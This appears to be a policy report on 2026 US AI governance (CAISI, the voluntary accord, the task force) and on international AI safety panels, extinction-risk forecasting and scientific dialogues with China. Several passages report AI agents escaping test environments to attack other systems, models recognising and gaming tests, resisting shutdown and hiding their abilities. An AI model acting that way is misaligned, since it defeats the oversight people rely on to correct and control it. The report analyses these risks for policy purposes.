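CAISI also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, to lead it. The White House had him removed after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then ran CAISI as well, and it still had no permanent head in November.

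By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later former officials told the Associated Press that staff were already reporting to the White House informally. Critics feared that political aides might soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the office more influence and money. Both could happen, and the events of June suggest that CAISI's distance from the decision-makers had not helped it.

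Other offices were losing technical people too. Sriram Krishnan, who had designed much of the administration's AI policy with Sacks, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, both planned to leave by the end of June. Lind's office had only a few dozen staff and had led much of the drafting of the order. Special fellowships and the Tech Force programme were supposed to fill such gaps, but newcomers could not immediately replace people who knew how the scheme was meant to work. Cairncross and Bessent were also at odds. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

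Some members of Congress want to write CAISI into law so that a president cannot easily abolish or ignore it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Legal status alone would give limited protection. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, still exists in law but has no money.

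### An accord and a task force

Concern about loss of control grew in late summer, after AI agents escaped from companies' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Trump at first dismissed it. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 29 September he hosted a lunch for AI company leaders at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

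On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Vance, Bessent, the defence secretary and Sacks. None of them is an AI researcher. The group reports to Trump and Wiles and is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

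The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Its report is due in February 2027, shortly after the Pentagon committee's. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work in mid-October by telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

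Trump's statements continued to vary. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Apart from the "hoax" remark, these positions are fairly consistent. Trump accepts that there is a danger and companies should do something about it, but he does not want a law requiring them to.

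### The companies bring a second warning

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer confirm whom it is dealing with, so a serious break could expose bank payments and government files. Both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they told the US government first. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping the methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

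On 2 December, before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

The companies gave officials a specific problem, time to respond before the public knew, and a remedy that already existed. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the MAUD report had persuaded British and American officials for similar reasons, though the companies' evidence was much easier to check than an estimate of critical mass. But in April and again in December, the government learned about a new danger from the companies that had created it.

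### Why cyberattack came first

Despite years of warnings about advanced AI, US government policy in early 2025 was still to remove safeguards. Mythos changed that policy in weeks. Officials who doubted the warning about the model could ask an engineer whether a flaw it had found was real. The danger also fell under existing duties, because the Treasury already had to protect the banks and the NSA had to protect classified networks. Treasury Secretary Bessent could see why he should act without holding any view about human extinction.

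The Biden administration had created the US AI Safety Institute in response to the earlier arguments, so in 2026 the government already had testers and agreements with the companies. Without that earlier work, the White House might have reacted just as fast but with even less idea of how to test a model. Besides Mythos, officials were influenced by a desire to stay ahead of China and to use the new models themselves.

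One drawback of demonstrations is that governments tend to organise themselves around whatever they have just seen. The June order measures hacking and puts hacking experts in charge. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon. If it does, mostly different agencies will have the relevant knowledge. Loss of control is even harder to demonstrate, because a convincing demonstration might be a disaster. The agents that escaped in 2026 were a mild example and led to a voluntary accord and a request for reports, whereas a model's hacking skill led to export controls.

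Some of the work to prevent hacking should also help prevent loss of control. An AI system trying to escape its developers' control would probably exploit the same kinds of software flaws a criminal would, so fixing them makes escape harder. But fixing flaws doesn't stop a model from misusing access its developer has given it.

### Sensible, or capture?

Supporters of the administration's approach can say that the government had little choice. Only the companies have the models and the computers to run them, and they employ most of the people who understand them. They will therefore see a new danger first, and they may be slow to tell officials who treat them as opponents. A voluntary scheme took weeks to set up, whereas a law might have taken years and been out of date when it passed. The companies also reported unwelcome facts about their own products. Anthropic delayed selling Mythos,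 and both companies spoke up about the cryptography when they could have kept quiet.

Critics see regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it. The companies choose what to show, when and to whom, and a warning that a model is too powerful to release also promotes the model. The early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 after industry lobbying. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks. Sacks co-chairs the council, whose members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The September accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

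The record shows that the government depends on a few companies and treats them differently according to who has influence with which official. Amazon took its worries about Anthropic to the treasury secretary rather than to CAISI, and that choice seems to have been effective. The record does not fit simple capture, because a captured government would not have blacklisted Anthropic or pushed the company's best models offline, and OpenAI wanted a stronger testing office than the White House did.

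Relying on AI companies for the first warning of a danger is safer when the government can check what they say. It is fairly safe for software flaws and cryptography, because the government's own experts can test the result. Evidence about loss of control is mostly inside the companies, in training records and the behaviour of unreleased models, and neither the June order nor the accord is known to give officials a right to see it. The government can make a company withdraw a model, as it did in June, but it gave little weight to the one civilian office that had tested that model.

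## International scientific panels and dialogues on AI

Few governments have a body like Britain's AISI or the American CAISI. Most, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). That panel and the slightly older International AI Safety Report summarise the science for them. Both are modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but neither submits its text to governments for approval. Government approval of the IPCC's text makes its conclusions hard for a government to disown.

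### How the climate panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors assess published studies and do no new research. They state how sure they are of each finding, using words with fixed meanings. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them in reviewing the second. The IPCC appoints editors to check that the authors have considered every substantive comment (IPCC, 2024).

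The authors then condense their findings into a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates and authors meet for several days and discuss it line by line until everyone agrees. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* calls this step "approval". Delegates may change the wording only if the full report supports the change, according to MeteoSwiss, Switzerland's weather service. The chapters behind the summary need only "acceptance", which involves no line-by-line discussion.

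A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. But the procedure is slow. A full round of reports takes five to seven years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). The procedure also encourages caution. Delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary that closed the IPCC's sixth round, and EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among those that weakened its message. Approval also does not bind a country permanently. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

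AI changes too fast for a six-year timetable. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific review of general-purpose AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, published the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says the second edition's findings were meant to inform a summit in India later that month.

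More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel, but the chair and the experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio (2026). The nominees, including one from China, gave only technical feedback, and the report endorses no particular policy. Bengio's team did not have to negotiate the text with governments, so it could also issue two shorter updates between the editions.

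Britain has more influence than other countries over how the work gets done. Its government commissioned the report, and the staff who support Bengio, the chair, work inside AISI (IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*). Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a sceptical minister could say that he had made up his mind beforehand, although the report is more cautious than he is.

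The 2025 edition defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing this, but experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

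The first update, in October 2025, added that some models could recognise tests and might behave differently during them. The second, in November, dealt mainly with safeguards and risk management. In the 2026 edition, the experts still judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but said systems were getting better at relevant skills such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release.

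The conclusion about current systems stayed much the same, but the evidence for it became less reliable. This is useful for ministers to know because a reassuring test result from 2026 deserves less trust than the same result from 2024.

### The UN's panel of 40

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed them, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and he then proposed a list to the assembly. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from every region, which preempts the complaint about representation that developing countries made against the early IPCC.

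The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but in February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. The assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). The American delegate argued that the panel, which has two American members, went beyond the UN's mandate.

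The vote did not stop the panel, but it showed that support from most of the world's governments may achieve little on AI. By the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The 118 countries that take no part in major discussions of AI governance, most of them in the global South, may gain more from the panel's work because they have few other sources of independent advice.

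Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. They published the preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the members were appointed, in time for the following week's meeting of governments in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and cannot set or enforce rules.

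The members wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members argued that the danger grows as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that existing oversight works poorly on models that hide their abilities or intentions. They also pointed to AI's growing role in AI research, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and so make control harder. They described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, much like Collingridge's, in which proof may come too late to act on.

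Governments did not help word the text. It represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell from this disclaimer which points members doubted. In a United Nations (2026) press release, the co-chairs went further under their own names. Ressa called the risks to societies, security and "our species" too high.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
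|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN bodies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | Teams of scientists, one for each chapter | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members |
| Governments' part | Comment on drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback | Appoint the members |
| Final say over the text | Authors and governments jointly, for the summary | The chair and the experts | The members |
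| Pace | Five to seven years | About a year, with updates in between | A year, with short briefs in between |
| Treatment of uncertainty | Words tied to ranges of probability | Describes the spread of expert opinion | Broad consensus, which no member need endorse in full |

The two AI bodies are less independent than the table suggests. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and other experts have worked on both. Agreement between them therefore gives an official weaker evidence than agreement between two fully separate bodies would.

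### The case against extinction probabilities

Neither AI body has estimated the probability of human extinction. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on such estimates, though not to people making them.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a government that restricts AI because of an estimated probability of existential catastrophe must therefore be able to explain where the estimate came from. They know of only three ways to justify such an estimate, and argue that all three fail.

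Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Nobody can tell from these comparisons whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make it possible to estimate the risk of an event without past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no such theory exists.

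In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants used their own judgement to estimate existential risks and tried to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38%.

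Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. If an event's real chance is one in a million, she overstates it by a factor of ten thousand, yet this hardly affects her average score. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

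That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough, including roughly 1,000 on events with a chance below 1%. That is still an enormous record, and the rare events in it would be ordinary ones, which may have little in common with extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule adds to the bias, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They compare arguing from a tiny probability of an almost unlimited loss to Pascal's wager.

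They still recommend that governments adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also recommend forecasting nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk.

### Does uncertainty favour waiting?

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no past cases. This misses the point, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events but deny that p(doom) estimates are good enough to justify coercion.

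*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defended numerical forecasts because they make forecasters accountable, since anyone can check later who was right about AI progress. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, which had an interest in the answer. The argument is sound for progress on benchmarks, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with it there, but nobody could check a forecast of extinction if it came true.

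Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay. Englander asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander also suggested that if a good policy should still help when the risk is negligible, it should also help when the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a product whose dangers fall on the people who choose to use it, but it is harder to defend when a company's mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk, because then allowing the work also needs a justification. The dispute is therefore partly about who should have to prove what, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

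Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about how officials interpret these estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Their claim about inflated estimates has held up less well, at least as a reason to relax. The UN panel observes that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, much sooner than many experts had predicted. This shows that forecasters do not always exaggerate what AI will do, though it does not show that anyone has underestimated the risk of extinction.

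### What panels lose by leaving numbers out

Bengio's experts described disagreement in words, which avoided giving false precision to a guess. This probably also helped them avoid conflict, because people who thought loss of control implausible and people who thought it likely could both accept a sentence saying that experts disagreed. An average of their estimates might have satisfied neither group.

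But a finance minister can do little with that sentence. It leaves out how many experts hold each view and whether "likely" means 60% or 95%. With the invented costs in this report's opening example, a 10% chance of danger favoured acting early and a 5% chance favoured waiting, and the sentence is consistent with both figures. Someone in the ministry will still have to choose a figure, perhaps without writing it down, and nobody outside the ministry will be able to question it.

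The IPCC's fixed vocabulary would not solve this by itself, since climate scientists can base their ranges on measurements and physical models. A panel on AI could instead publish each member's estimate and reasoning, without averaging the estimates. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests a useful test for any such forecast, which is whether it includes its assumptions and the observations that would change it. A member who wrote "5%, but 20% if a model copies itself out of a secure laboratory" would tell officials what to watch for, even if both numbers were poor estimates.

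### Pugwash and the AI dialogues

Scientists can raise proposals at unofficial meetings that would be difficult to raise on official panels because a government might find them embarrassing. Scientists on both sides of the Cold War used such meetings. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped start the Pugwash conferences, first held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Scientists from the West and the Soviet bloc attended as individuals, but some also advised their governments and could bring them ideas that no one had formally proposed.

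Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the treaty limiting missile defences, among others. Rotblat and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Governments also had their own reasons to want those treaties, so Pugwash's share of the credit is uncertain. Its advantage over Bohr's attempt in 1944 is clearer, because Pugwash scientists could speak to the Soviets without first persuading a government, as Bohr had to persuade Churchill.

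The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow this model. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started them in October 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell. Five had taken place by 2026, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Each produced a joint statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" that AI development should not cross, and recalled that cooperation during the Cold War had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" (Silicon UK). In Shanghai they discussed AI systems whose aims differ from what their developers intended.

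At the first meeting, Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before training or deploying a system. Russell added that if they could not, "they cannot build or deploy their systems" (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). No government has adopted this requirement, which puts the burden of proof on developers, the reverse of Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

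### Did Chinese officials listen?

The best evidence that contact with foreign scientists affected Chinese institutions is indirect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to Britain's institute, to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then attended the Bletchley summit and signed the 2023 extinction statement, and several of them worked for years to make AI safety part of China's AI policy.

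Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has spoken to officials directly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. Zeng also signed the 2023 statement, contributed to Bengio's report, and helped launch the research network AIR Net (2025) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Because the same few people take part in so many forums, it is nearly impossible to tell which forum influenced governments.

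China's government did not seem receptive when warnings from Anthropic researchers made headlines in September 2026. It dismissed them as "fearmongering", and an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, did not mention extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Beijing also rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). But The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, found that policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers the researchers described.

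Two months later, on 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, printed a much starker warning. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in an extract on 27 November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

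The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to remain under human control but does not propose slowing its development. He or she blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust needed for joint risk assessment, and suggests that governments begin with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief. *Qiushi* is authoritative, but some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

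Nobody has shown that the dialogues led to the essay, and there are other plausible causes. In July, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), which described how OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Zhong treated the attack as proof that the American approach paid too little attention to safety, so writing about AI safety was also a way to criticize a rival. The November essay came out three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, when an official journal had reason to present China as responsible about AI.

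The dialogues may have influenced one part of Zhong's article, which quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of escaping control completely. Hinton had attended the Shanghai dialogue just before that conference. He might have gone to the conference anyway, but the estimate that reached the Party's website was the kind of number that Bengio's report and the UN panel leave out.

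After the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The short Chinese account of their talks gave few further details.
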